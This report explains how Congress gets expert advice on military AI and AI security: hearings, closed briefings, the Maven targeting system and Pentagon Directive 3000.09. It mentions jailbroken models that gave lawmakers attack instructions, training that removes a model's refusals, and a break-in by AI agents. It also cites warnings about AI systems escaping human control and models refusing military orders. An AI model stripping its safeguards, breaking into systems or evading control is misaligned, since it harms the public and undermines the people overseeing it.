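# What Congress Has Been Told About Military AI, AI and Biosecurity, and the Security of AI Hardware and Software

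## How does expert advice on AI reach Congress and federal agencies?

The United States Congress writes the laws on artificial intelligence (AI), funds the government's use of it, and oversees the agencies that buy, test and regulate it. Few members of Congress have a technical background, so they depend on advice from people who do, such as company executives, academics, current and former officials, and campaigners. They receive some of this advice in public hearings and some in private. Much of it concerns three national security issues: AI in military systems, the use of AI to cause biological harm, and the protection of the data, code, models and chips that make up an AI system.

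### Models, weights and compute

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers set the weights through training. They feed the model text or other data, measure how far its output is from the wanted output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model such as ChatGPT is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Later rounds of training make it follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

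A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, train it further, or train it to stop refusing requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them.

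Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and it comes from specialised chips. At a House Science Committee hearing in June 2023, the investor Shahin Farshchi put the cost of training the most advanced models at more than $100 million (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, proposed that companies report any training run above 10^26 operations. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to complete that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Installations of that size are hard to hide, which is one reason so many proposals to Congress start with the chips.

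### One hearing, from invitation to record

On 4 June 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) and what they mean for critical infrastructure. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, three days later.

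Nobody has a right to testify. Committee staff look for suitable witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a letter of invitation, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members. The minority party usually gets its witness by informal agreement with the majority. In June, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, listed four witnesses. The "Democratic witness" was Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. The other three came from the industry or a body it supports: Sandra Joyce of Google, Jack Cable of the software security start-up Corridor, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose six member firms include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

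*Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025), published in the Congressional Record, requires the chair to announce a hearing a week ahead. The House Homeland Security Committee's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2026) came out on 28 May, seven days before the hearing. Witnesses should file a written statement at least 48 hours before they appear. Those from outside government attach a curriculum vitae and disclose related federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

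A witness's argument is usually in the written statement. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to a Senate panel in November 2023. His written statement, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, opens with three recommendations and then defends each at length, with notes citing the evidence and a description of the legal powers he thought the executive branch lacked.

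Very little of that fits into the five minutes each witness has to speak. Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the subcommittee, first put all four witnesses under oath. Most committees rarely do this, according to the companion guide to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The witnesses then summarized their testimony. Cable said that only 6% of the 1,500 software vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had a fix. The figure means little because he did not say how long the software's makers had had to write fixes.

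Members then question the panel for five minutes each, starting with the chair and the senior minority member. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that for over a year he had asked every cybersecurity panel before the subcommittee whether it was a good idea to let companies sell advanced AI chips to China, and that not one witness had said yes. That is some evidence of expert opinion, though one would not expect to find the policy's defenders on cybersecurity panels. Some questions fall outside a witness's field. When Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked Meserole whether the country needed an open-weight strategy, Meserole replied that his organisation worked on safety and security and that he could not speak to it.

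Ogles closed by telling the witnesses that members might send them further questions to answer in writing and that the record would stay open for ten days. He had also asked them to send ideas on antitrust law directly to him, and advice sent that way does not have to become part of the record.

Committees usually publish a transcript, although House rules do not strictly require it. The Homeland Security Committee's own rules do, for any open hearing. The official version can take months, so people first work from the video and from unofficial transcripts such as Hendrix's, which comes with a warning about small errors and in places has "open way" instead of "open-weight". The official record may also be incomplete on its own. In one printed record from the present Congress, the House lists the witnesses' oral statements and refers readers to an online repository for the written ones.

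### Roundtables, briefings and commissions

The June hearing followed months of private meetings on the same subject. The Homeland Security rules for a members' briefing require only that the chair notify members. They don't require public notice, a written statement or a transcript.

The private meetings were partly the companies' preference. Briefly's *Scoop*, a repost of a March 2026 Axios story, reports that AI companies moved to have lower-level executives testify in public and their leaders attend largely closed roundtables later. The committee's spokesperson said the closed format allowed "more substantive discussions". On 22 April researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security showed House members "jailbroken" models, meaning models without their safeguards. Members told reporters as they left that the models had given them instructions for attacks and that the presenters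 had concealed the models' names, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that the two companies gave committee staff separate classified briefings the next day. In May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members.

There are good reasons to hold some briefings in private. A working demonstration of how to attack a water system should not be public, and an executive may be franker without cameras. But outsiders cannot check what is said in these briefings. The public account of the Mythos session comes from two unnamed people, one of them a committee aide, in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), and from similar sources elsewhere. In these accounts, the briefers were Anthropic's own staff.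 According to CyberScoop, one was Logan Graham, who runs the company's team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Graham had testified publicly to the same subcommittee in December 2025, alongside other witnesses and with members' questions on the record. The May session had no witnesses from outside the company, and members' questions were not on the record.

Roundtables can be more open than this. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held one on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", and the AP news agency named and quoted the speakers. The members did much of the talking. They raised chatbots in federal offices, sexual deepfakes, energy use and models that might refuse military orders. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might bring about "our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI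 would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Exchanges like this show what worries legislators, but they are a poor guide to the evidence because nobody has to set out a case in full.

Individual members of Congress can also convene experts. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). The speakers were the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). They met senators on 16 September 2026. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article in the Greek edition of HuffPost, notes that one Republican senator attended and that there were no minutes or sworn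 testimony. Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" reached the public through NBC News, which NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) quotes. There is no record of any reasoning he gave the senators for that figure.

The largest closed consultation so far was the Senate's series of AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine forums between September and December 2023, bringing together technology executives, union leaders, civil-rights advocates and researchers without the press present. The four senators published the resulting policy roadmap in May 2024, which gives their conclusions but does not identify who persuaded them.

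Other channels are slower. Inglesby's centre founded the Capitol Hill Steering Committee on Pandemic Preparedness and Health Security in 2020 with members of both chambers and former officials. By late 2023 it had held more than 20 sessions for congressional offices, to teach rather than to take evidence. Congress also creates advisory commissions by law. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reported in April 2025, included both sitting legislators and outside experts, and had a staff and several years to produce recommendations. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked between 2018 and 2021, drew all its members from outside Congress. A commission can test a claim over months, which no hearing can do, and legislators who sit on one can take its proposals back to their own committees. But commissions are slow for a field in which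 new models appear every few weeks.

### Advice to agencies

Agencies get expert advice from standing advisory boards, such as the Defense Innovation Board at the Pentagon. A 1972 law generally requires these boards to hold open meetings and make their minutes public, with exceptions for classified business. Agencies also publish requests for comment. Anyone may reply, and the agencies often post the replies. In June, Meserole said his organisation had answered the White House's 2025 request on its AI Action Plan by urging the government to build its own expertise in testing models.

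The third way is direct contact between companies and officials, almost none of which becomes public. OpenAI told Axios that it briefed the White House the same week it briefed House staff in April. Meserole said that leading developers have bilateral agreements to share information with agencies. Government Executive could not establish which agencies had access to Mythos, apart from reports that the National Security Agency did. Two days before the June hearing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI models. According to Ogles, it calls for a classified process to measure the models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to them. Guariglia objected that this kind of secrecy hides mistakes, and that nothing in the order would stop agencies from hoarding the software flaws they find to exploit later.

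Meserole complained instead that policymakers had now been surprised three times, by ChatGPT, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the latest models capable of hacking, though specialists had seen each of them coming. He proposed closer and earlier contact between companies and government. His organisation runs one such channel among companies, so he has a stake in the matter. Both men can be right, since officials may need to know sooner and the public may need to know what officials were told.

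### One security problem, many committees

Legislators tend to treat the three matters as one problem, and they have some technical reason to. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in software can also answer questions about viruses or summarise intelligence for a commander. It runs on the same kind of chip for all these tasks, and whoever steals its weights gets all of these abilities. In his opening statement in June, Ogles went from hacking to biological weapons to Chinese open-weight models within a few minutes. He linked them through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can copy a model's skills without its safeguards. Matheny's list for the Science Committee in 2023 had already combined controls built into chips, security against model theft, and safety tests before release.

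The argument has limits. Inglesby's 2023 statement distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins, and a rule for one may not affect the other. Much military software is not a frontier model either.

Congress, for its part, divides the problem among committees whose jurisdictions long predate it.

| Committee | Its share of the three matters |
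|---|---|
| Armed Services (House and Senate) | The Pentagon, its weapons and its purchases of AI |
| Energy and Commerce (House) | Public health, including biosecurity, and consumer technology |
| Science, Space, and Technology (House) | Research agencies and the standards institute NIST, home of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models |
| Homeland Security (House) | Terrorism, critical infrastructure and the civilian cyber agency, CISA |
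| Judiciary (House and Senate) | Criminal, surveillance, antitrust and copyright law |
| Banking (Senate) | Export controls, which in the House belong to Foreign Affairs |
| Select Committee on China (House) | Investigations and recommendations, without power to advance bills |

Witnesses and members often raise AI issues in one committee that fall under another. Meserole told the Homeland Security subcommittee that his member companies had not even discussed how to counter distillation because they feared antitrust law, which falls under Judiciary. The chip sales Magaziner raised fall under Foreign Affairs. Committees can work together, as Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China have done since April 2026 in a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in American products. Magaziner also asked where the government should vet frontier models before release. He said that the executive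 order gave the lead to the Treasury, that a draft bill would give it to the Commerce Department, and that a colleague had made the case for CISA. Each option would put a different set of committees in charge of oversight.

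## What have witnesses said AI does in the US military?

On 14 May 2026, three technology officials from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) told a House Armed Services subcommittee how the department uses AI. Emil Michael is the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. Cameron Stanley heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which now reports to Michael. Owen West had spent seven weeks as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. All three described their own programmes, and no outside witness was there to dispute what they said.

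Don Bacon, the Nebraska Republican who chaired the hearing, asked Stanley, Michael and West what each had done that directly improved combat capability, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. Stanley chose the Maven Smart System, a command system that he said was in use at every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations. Michael chose a quicker route for new companies to sell munitions and the merger of the Pentagon's innovation offices. West chose Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion competition to buy cheap armed drones. The first-round winner used drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. But a pilot can fly such a drone by hand, so the competition is poor evidence of AI in combat. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) lists a semi-autonomous drone swarm as still in testing. Maven was the only system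 the three men discussed that had clearly brought AI into a war.

### How Maven gets from sensor data to a recommendation

Maven started in 2017 with a narrower purpose. Analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, and engineers thought a model could scan the video for them and flag what mattered. Stanley wrote that the engineers were right but that this wasn't enough, because the analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens. The current system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, combines the detection models with the map, other intelligence and planning tools in one program.

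*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of how Maven works. The system first brings data together. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents arrive in different formats, and the software puts them on one map with the positions of friendly forces. Aalok Mehta, who directs the think tank's AI centre, called the system "essentially an overlay" in Al-Monitor (2026). Combining the data may matter as much as the AI. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

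The next step is detection. People label many images of an object, such as a missile launcher, and a computer-vision model learns which visual patterns go with the label. When the model detects a similar pattern in new footage, it draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. Because the model relies on resemblance to its training images, it can miss a launcher under a net or label a lorry as a launcher. An analyst is supposed to check the label before anyone acts on it.

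The user then selects the object as a target. The software finds the aircraft and weapons within reach and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. In the public demonstrations, the software's recommendation covers how to hit a target, not whether the object in the yellow box is a lawful target or who is standing next to it.

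More recently, Palantir added language models. So far it has used Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. A former Maven official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Another official, unnamed, gave her a personal estimate that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

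CSIS also describes better evidence, from an Army exercise series in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting team of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war team that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in US history. But this result comes from an exercise, and military networks and sensors had improved over the twenty years in between, so Maven does not account for all of the saving in labour.

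### What does the figure of 13,000 targets show?

Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but does not explain how it got that figure.

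The figure does show that the system is well past the pilot stage and that the military relied on it in a large war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March, during the war, that his forces were using AI tools to sift data, and said that humans always made the final decision to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

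Stanley's statement is much weaker evidence that AI made the campaign more effective. "Enabled" could mean that Maven found a target nobody knew about, or that it displayed an air base that had been on target lists for decades. Stanley did not say how many of the 13,000 fell into each group, how many strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting, or how many civilians died. He also did not estimate how many targets the same aircraft and missiles could have struck with the older methods. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much of the total is due to AI and how much to the size of the force.

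Stanley's claims about speed are also hard to interpret. He said the systems had cut targeting from days to seconds. His written statement includes that claim, but a page later it says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from "weeks to hours". The two figures may refer to different stages of the work, with detection taking seconds and agreeing who strikes what taking hours. If so, the slower figure is the better measure of how fast the whole process runs.

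Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, came closest to testing these claims. She asked how the department considers civilian harm when it designs and tests AI for targeting. Stanley first said this was a matter for other offices. When she pressed him, he said his staff looked at the risk "every day", that AI and humans each make mistakes on their own, and that the combination makes better decisions. That may well be true, and the Pentagon could check it against its own strike records, but Stanley gave no error rate for the software, the analysts or the two together.

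### Chatbots, supplies and contracts

Most people who use AI at the Pentagon do not work on targeting. GenAI.mil is a website that gives the Pentagon's three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial language models. The written *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026) called the site's growth arguably the fastest adoption of advanced AI in the history of the federal government. The figures the two officials supplied for the same hearing did not always agree.

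| Measure | Written statements | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil users | Stanley: over 1.2 million; Michael: over 1.4 million | Michael: 1.4 million |
| Prompts typed | Michael: over 65 million | Michael: over 69 million |
| AI agents built | Stanley: over 60,000 | Michael: 100,000 |
| Fastest contract award by Stanley's office | Stanley: 45 days | Stanley: six days |

Some of the gaps probably come from counting on different dates. The number of prompts is more informative than the number of users. The 1.4 million users sent 69 million prompts over five months, which is about 49 each, or ten a month, so the average user had tried the service without depending on it. Use seems to have grown since. In September, Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using it, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used any AI in the department before, according to MeriTalk.

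Michael wrote that people use the service to draft reports, write code and work on operational problems. He gave the example of the 18th Airborne Corps, where nine writers used GenAI.mil to produce an operations order for an exercise in six weeks. An operations order for a corps is more than 2,000 pages long and used to take a team of writers six to nine months.

Michael did not say how anyone checked those 2,000 pages. Craig Martell, then in Stanley's job, had raised this problem with the same subcommittee in March 2024, in a hearing printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). He said that language models still invented things and that he was comfortable with them only where someone could easily check the output. He wanted them to help experts and worried about novices using them in place of experts. By that standard,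 a first draft for experienced staff officers is a reasonable use. Another use in Stanley's statement, agents that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", is more worrying, because the person asking may be the least able to spot a wrong answer.

Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, focused instead on shares Michael had owned in xAI, which held a $200 million contract to put its Grok models on Pentagon systems. Michael said he had gained 500% on the shares. He said the contract was signed before he had authority over the office that signed it, and that once he had that authority, he stayed out of all xAI matters until he sold. Khanna said he was satisfied.

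Logistics is further behind. Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, complained that service members still track stock in Excel while retailers know where every toothbrush is. Stanley replied that this was mainly a data problem, and that commercial tools would help once the data was in order. The officials described projects such as a decision tool for supplies at Indo-Pacific Command, but gave no results. Contracting is also behind. The award times in the table are for buying AI, and are due in large part to flexible contracts that Congress allows. Stanley did not mention a pilot that uses AI to speed up contracting itself until September.

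### What has the public heard about cyber operations?

The Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee held a public hearing on AI in cyber operations on 25 March 2025, just after a closed session with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Stanley's office. The three public witnesses do not run cyber operations, so the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), is mostly about what AI could do.

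David Ferris of the AI company Cohere said AI can pick out unusual activity in large amounts of data, combine reports from many sources and give early warning, leaving people free to decide what to do. He argued that language models can reason about situations that older, rule-based software cannot handle. He said hostile states were already using AI to automate intrusions and write more convincing phishing messages, so the Pentagon should use it in both attack and defence. He also favoured small models built for one task, which can run on a laptop or a closed network. Cohere sells such models, but his point about closed networks is sound.

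Dan Tadross of Scale AI spoke mainly about "agentic warfare", in which AI agents do much of a headquarters' routine staff work while people supervise. His company was building a first version for two combatant commands. He said the Pentagon had not launched a new AI programme in nearly a decade, and asked for shared data infrastructure, a five-year goal for putting AI to use, and budgets that suit software. Scale AI's business includes preparing data, so it stood to gain from the shared data infrastructure.

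Jim Mitre of RAND, who looked furthest ahead, asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%. A country with such a model might disable an enemy's networks so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back. Mitre also warned of a gradual shift in military power, AI helping amateurs build weapons, systems escaping human control, and an unstable race between states. He did not say how likely any of these were, but he argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify planning ahead, experimenting with the latest models, and having officials who understand them.

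Fourteen months later, Anthropic was showing House members Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software. The idea now seems less remote, though a model that could disarm a country would have to be far more capable.

### What was holding the Pentagon back, and what still is?

Congress had been asking for some time why the military was slow to adopt AI. In April 2023, the same Senate subcommittee heard from RAND's Jason Matheny, Palantir's Shyam Sankar and the technologist Josh Lospinoso, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023). Witnesses before a House panel that July named procurement among several major obstacles, according to C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023).

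The oldest complaint is about the military's data. In the July hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang said the Pentagon produced more than 22 terabytes a day and wasted most of it. Eight months later Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Martell when the military would stop throwing away data from F-35 fighters for lack of storage. Martell did not know, and in a written answer in the committee's record he deferred to the F-35 programme's own data officer. In 2025 Tadross said units were still wiping or shelving hard drives after exercises. Stanley's answer to Finstad shows that data was still a problem in 2026, at least outside the systems his office had connected for the war.

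Procurement has changed more. Stanley's 45 days is fast, although Martell said in 2024 that many contracts with small and unconventional companies took 30 to 60 days. The delays witnesses described in 2026 mostly come after a company has something to sell. Michael said new firms get stuck at qualification and testing and need time on military ranges. West also cited shortages of secure buildings for classified work and the wait for an "authority to operate", the approval a company needs before its software can run on a Pentagon network. Wang and Tadross had both complained that nothing had followed Maven, but by May Stanley's office had launched seven fast-track projects modelled on it.

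Computing power was a secondary concern in 2025, when Mitre mentioned that the Pentagon's technical staff often lacked it. By 2026 it was the subject of a large construction programme. Stanley described national computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, regional centres of at least 10 megawatts, and portable units for use near the front. He wrote that new infrastructure otherwise takes three to five years to come online.

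The department is also still short of staff. In 2023 Wang wanted rapid training for the whole workforce, and in 2026 Michael said the department was "really in need of cyber talent". A newer problem is that equipment can arrive before people know how to use it. Maven is rolling out so fast that the U.S. Army is hurrying to teach it, with a standard operator course of eight hours.

### The case for speed, and the doubts

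China has been the main argument for going faster at all of these hearings, but witnesses have disagreed about who is ahead. In July 2023 Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute said the newest AI might be moving the advantage back to the United States. At the same hearing, Wang said China was on course to spend three times as much on AI as the US government. In 2025 Tadross thought the United States had lost a clear lead, with China now ahead on data, level on algorithms and behind only on computing. According to MeriTalk, Stanley said in September 2026 that American industry was ahead and would stay ahead, and that slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament". All four wanted the United States to move faster or keep up its pace, so that recommendation cannot depend much on who is ahead.

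Stanley's spending figures also call for caution. His written statement cites unnamed experts who put China's state investment in energy and computing for AI at "upwards of $150–300 billion" over recent decades. When he spoke, he said "upwards of $300 billion", making the top of the range the minimum. He compared the written figure with tens of billions in federal money. But the same statement says that private firms put more than $400 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, and the Pentagon plans to use what they build.

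Mitre made a better argument for speed, which is that in military history the advantage has gone to the side that uses a new technology rather than the side that invents it. He also said that dependence on AI creates new weaknesses, and that the Pentagon should work out in advance how a system could go wrong and how to cut it off.

Witnesses who called for faster adoption often called for testing too. Wang made testing one of his five priorities. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the company DataRobot, urged faster adoption in 2023 but warned that well-meant systems had already harmed the people they were meant to help because they got too little scrutiny. In 2025 Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked for guardrails and benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Tadross told her that public benchmarks were often in models' training data, which inflated their scores. He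 and Ferris both recommended private tests built around real military tasks. Scale AI sells such tests, but the problem is real, and a good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a headquarters.

Tadross also advised the Pentagon to experiment where the risk is low and learn from the results. Maven has instead developed during operations, and Stanley told the House with pride that it was evolving "in real time" as troops used it. The rules for using such systems are late. When Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, quoted General David Petraeus's complaint that the services had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations, West agreed that they needed one and said work had begun. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort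 to link sensors and commanders. Maven is now central to that effort, and the Pentagon wants $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system next year.

Martell's 2024 warning is the most relevant to Iran. He told the House Armed Services Committee that models are trained on past data and war changes what they have to recognise, so a model trained in peacetime will get worse as the fighting goes on. Someone has to measure the decline and retrain the model. He said the Pentagon was not doing this well enough and that he wished he had got further with it. "They are shipped and we continue to believe", he said. Stanley did not mention the problem in his written or spoken testimony in May. Thirty-eight days of strikes against an enemy with good reason to hide and disguise its equipment should have produced good data on how quickly Maven's detectors lose accuracy, but no member asked him for it.

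## Who decides on the use of force when AI recommends targets?

On 30 April 2026, two weeks before Stanley told the House about the 13,000 targets in Iran, Senator Jacky Rosen questioned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about AI and lethal strikes. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". He said the US terms of service included keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in every lethal targeting decision. According to Bloomberg, he did not directly answer when Rosen asked whether a human would always be in the loop.

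Hegseth described how the Pentagon worked at the time but did not commit it to working that way in future. He also did not say what an approval involves. An officer who studies the evidence on a building for an hour before approving a strike counts as a human in the loop, but so does one who glances at the yellow box on the screen and clicks. Critics of military AI worry about the second kind of approval.

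### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, as KTVZ notes, but it contains little about AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the two armed services committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from choosing and killing a person without real human control.

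The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. It also binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

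The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot. A commander can also exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target, and then letting the weapon find targets within those limits.

The phrase dates from 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the revision had not changed it, and that it had long been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate" undefined. There is a case for a flexible standard, since a ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles cannot deliberate like a planner choosing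 a building in a city. But without a definition, nobody can show that a commander used too little judgment.

The directive is more exact about which weapons need special permission. The answer depends mostly on who picks the target.

| Kind of system | Who picks the target | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, after a person activates it | Required before development and again before use |
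| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as missiles | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Not required |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment | The weapon | Not required |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Not required |
| System that is not a weapon system | Not applicable | The directive does not apply |

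A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator picks an individual target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. An instruction to attack any tank of a given model is too broad, so a weapon that searches for targets on that instruction is autonomous.

Three senior officials must then approve the weapon both before development and before it enters service. In the first review they check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or request the operator's input. In the second they check that tests were realistic and allowed for enemy countermeasures, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process when the military need is urgent. The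 directive therefore allows autonomous weapons under these conditions, although people often describe it as a ban.

### Why targeting software can avoid the senior review

Maven finds objects in sensor data and ranks ways to strike them, but a user selects the target. The Pentagon has two grounds for keeping such software out of the senior review.

It can argue that Maven is not a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and lawyers could dispute whether that definition covers software that passes targets to an aircraft. Even if they decided that it did, Maven would probably still avoid the review, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the ones selected and even time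 the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

If Maven were classed as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, train its operators, review its legality and use data sources that staff can audit. Its screens would have to support "informed and appropriate decisions". But the three senior officials would not have to approve it.

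Suppose the software marks 100 missile launchers and an analyst accepts all of them in ten minutes. The system formally counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected each target. If the software instead sent the same 100 targets straight to armed drones, without the analyst, the system would count as autonomous and need approval from top Pentagon officials, even though it would strike the same places. The classification depends on whether a person selects the targets, and the rule sets no minimum for how much time or information that person must have.

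Some in Congress want to close this gap. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes on Iran, and that the congressional proposal would require "some kind of governance around those too" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

### Michael tells the Senate that the directive needs updating

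The directive came up on 19 May 2026, when Michael and three officials from the military services appeared before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who was chairing, asked about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which The Cipher Brief describes as responsible for quickly developing, testing and fielding large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Ernst said the group's budget would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal year 2027.

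Ernst gave those figures aloud in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). Michael neither confirmed nor corrected them, though he had told another senator that his two big requests were the group and computing power. For comparison, the Army, Navy and Air Force officials beside him were asking for a combined total of just under $8 billion for science and technology.

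Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was "not designed to contemplate", and asked whether the Pentagon had formally reviewed its rules. Michael said the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that the Pentagon's policy office would lead the work. He did not say whether a formal review had taken place.

He said the Pentagon wants, for example, machines that find and destroy sea mines, a lesson from Iran. He said it also wants an interceptor in space, part of the planned Golden Dome missile defence, that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys. He expected different rules for different levels of risk, and thought the Pentagon should revise them more often.

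These are good examples of machines that have to act without waiting for a person, but they are among the easier cases because the target is a mine or a missile and a person may have no time to choose. The interceptor carries a serious risk, since mistaking a peaceful rocket launch for an attack could start a war. The directive would allow it anyway if the senior officials approved. Michael did not explain which part of the current text was an obstacle, and his examples are of little help in judging software that recommends buildings as targets, where a person often has time to check the recommendation.

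Elissa Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, who has introduced a bill on military AI, had said earlier that there should be a human being "in the conversation" in life-and-death decisions. She asked Michael how the country could keep its values and still win the race with China. He talked about chips, power, innovation, capital and the theft of American models, but not about who approves a strike. Slotkin later said that China's willingness to do bad things was no reason for the United States to have no rules. Ernst, a Republican, also wanted oversight that reflected American values.

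### The case that a person already decides

The Pentagon's best argument is that Maven does not fire weapons, and a person with the authority to do so orders each strike. If the order is unlawful, a commander is accountable for it, whatever the software recommended.

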